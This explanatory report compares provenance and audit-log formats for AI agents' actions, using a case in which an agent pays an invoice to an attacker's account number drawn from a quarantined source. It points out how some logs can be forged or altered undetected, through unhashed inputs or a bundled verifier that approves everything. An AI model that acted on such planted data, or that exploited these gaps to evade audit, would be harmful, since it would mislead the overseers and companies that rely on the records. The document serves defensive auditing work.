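A company that exchanges records with vendors needs a format the vendors can read. The most widely used is C2PA's format for Content Credentials, which calls the files used to make a new file its ingredients. If the vendor builds its invoice from a scanned form and a logo, the invoice's manifest can list both and include their manifests, much as R2 can have several parents. The format works for whole files, as long as no program drops the metadata, but it has no ready-made record for an account number that an agent copied into a message.

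SCITT, the IETF's architecture for signed statements and log receipts, can hold any kind of statement, so it does not specify what a statement about an agent should contain. Several people have proposed profiles, which add rules for a particular use. One of them, the Agent Action Capsule, records whether an agent's action went ahead, failed, timed out or was refused. According to Rampalli, a capsule may report a confirmed effect only if it includes a hash of the response the agent observed.

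A capsule doesn't record why the agent believed it should act. Rampalli proposes adding a reference to the permission for the action and a hash that commits to the state of the agent's memory. An auditor could then see that B was allowed to pay and did pay, but that the account number came from a source the memory system had quarantined. This is close to what the invoice case needs, but ordinary verifiers ignore the added fields, and checking them requires access to the agent's memory records. Rampalli's company, Glyphzero, says it may seek patents on some extensions, including linking provenance chains across organisations.

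### Individual drafts for agent receipts

The Agent Action Capsule and Rampalli's extension are Internet-Drafts by individuals, which anyone can submit to the IETF. A draft expires after at most six months unless somebody renews it, and it isn't a standard, even if its title contains the word "standard". Sahu lists seven other drafts that define linked records of agents' actions, so a company that picks a format now may well choose one that nobody else adopts.

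Sahu's own format stores one signed line per action, and each line contains a hash of the previous line's exact bytes. Its practical advantage over rival formats is that a verifier can check the links without agreeing on the order of fields or how numbers are written, although checking the signatures still requires that agreement. A verifier can't tell from the log alone whether someone has cut lines off the end, so Sahu suggests that an outside party keep a signed note of the latest hash and the number of lines. Like other action logs, it records actions in time order, so if A opens the invoice and then a calendar before writing its summary, the summary's line points to the calendar's line.

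*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packs an agent's whole session into one archive with the log, a signature, the public key and a small program that checks them. But the hash of each log entry covers only the entry's number, session, type, tool, cost, time and previous hash. It omits the inputs and outputs so that a company can shorten or black out sensitive text without breaking the chain. Someone could therefore replace the address of the invoice page, or the account number on it, and every check would still succeed. Stone also wrongly claims that storing the source code an agent ran gives cryptographic proof of what it ran, since the code is one of the inputs that the hash omits. A salted commitment to the inputs and outputs would have allowed the same redactions and still protected the data.

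The program in the archive is also a weakness, because a forger can include one that approves everything. Stone offers a separately distributed verifier, which a careful recipient should use instead. The same draft defines a much shorter record for a single web page, with the address, a hash of the page, the time and a signature. This record is closer to R0 than the full archive is. Stone gives the record's size as about 200 bytes, but the signature and the two hashes alone take 238 characters in the prescribed notation.

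### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's *Data Provenance Model for AI Agents*, part of the documentation for its agent governance toolkit, defines a record with the data's source, a content hash, what the agent did to the data, what decision it served, and how long to keep it. As of June 2026, the toolkit could log such records and prevent a session's confidentiality level from dropping after the agent had read something secret, but linked records with parent identifiers were still planned.

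The published design would not be enough for B even with those links. Its examples refer to parents by name, such as "prov-001", and the record has no field for a signature or a parent's hash, so somebody who can edit the store could change a parent without breaking any reference to it. The document also gives an outdated start date, 2 August 2026, for the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

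| Format | What it records | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifests | The history of a file and its ingredients | Published industry specification, in use |
| SCITT | Signed statements of any kind, with log receipts | Published by the IETF as RFC 9943 in June 2026 |
| Rampalli's extension | Links from an action to its permission and the agent's memory | Individual draft, expires 6 January 2027 |
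| Sahu's receipts | An agent's actions in order | Individual draft, expires 17 February 2027 |
| Stone's archives | An agent's session | Individual draft, expires 8 March 2027 |
| Microsoft's model | Source, processing and use of data | Record defined, linked chains planned as of June 2026 |
| Ghosh's PCM | Evidence for claims about the sender's session | Version 0.1, open source, from a single author |

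For the invoice chain, the company could use SCITT for signing and logging, and define its own format for records R0 to R3. It would then depend on only one published standard, but each vendor would have to learn the company's format.

### The May 2025 guidance

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the joint guidance from US agencies and their foreign partners, also covers data that AI systems work with in operation, which would include the invoice page. It offers best practices and recommendations, so the company isn't obliged to follow them.

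The first of ten recommendations in Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, on provenance, is that companies should use signed, append-only ledgers, take in data only from trusted and, where feasible, authoritative sources, and keep detailed records of how they obtained, processed and changed the data.

Following the advice on sources would have been enough to stop the payment to the attacker, because the authoritative source for a bank account number is the finance department's vendor file. Following the rest of the advice requires records like R0 to R3 and a log to store them in.
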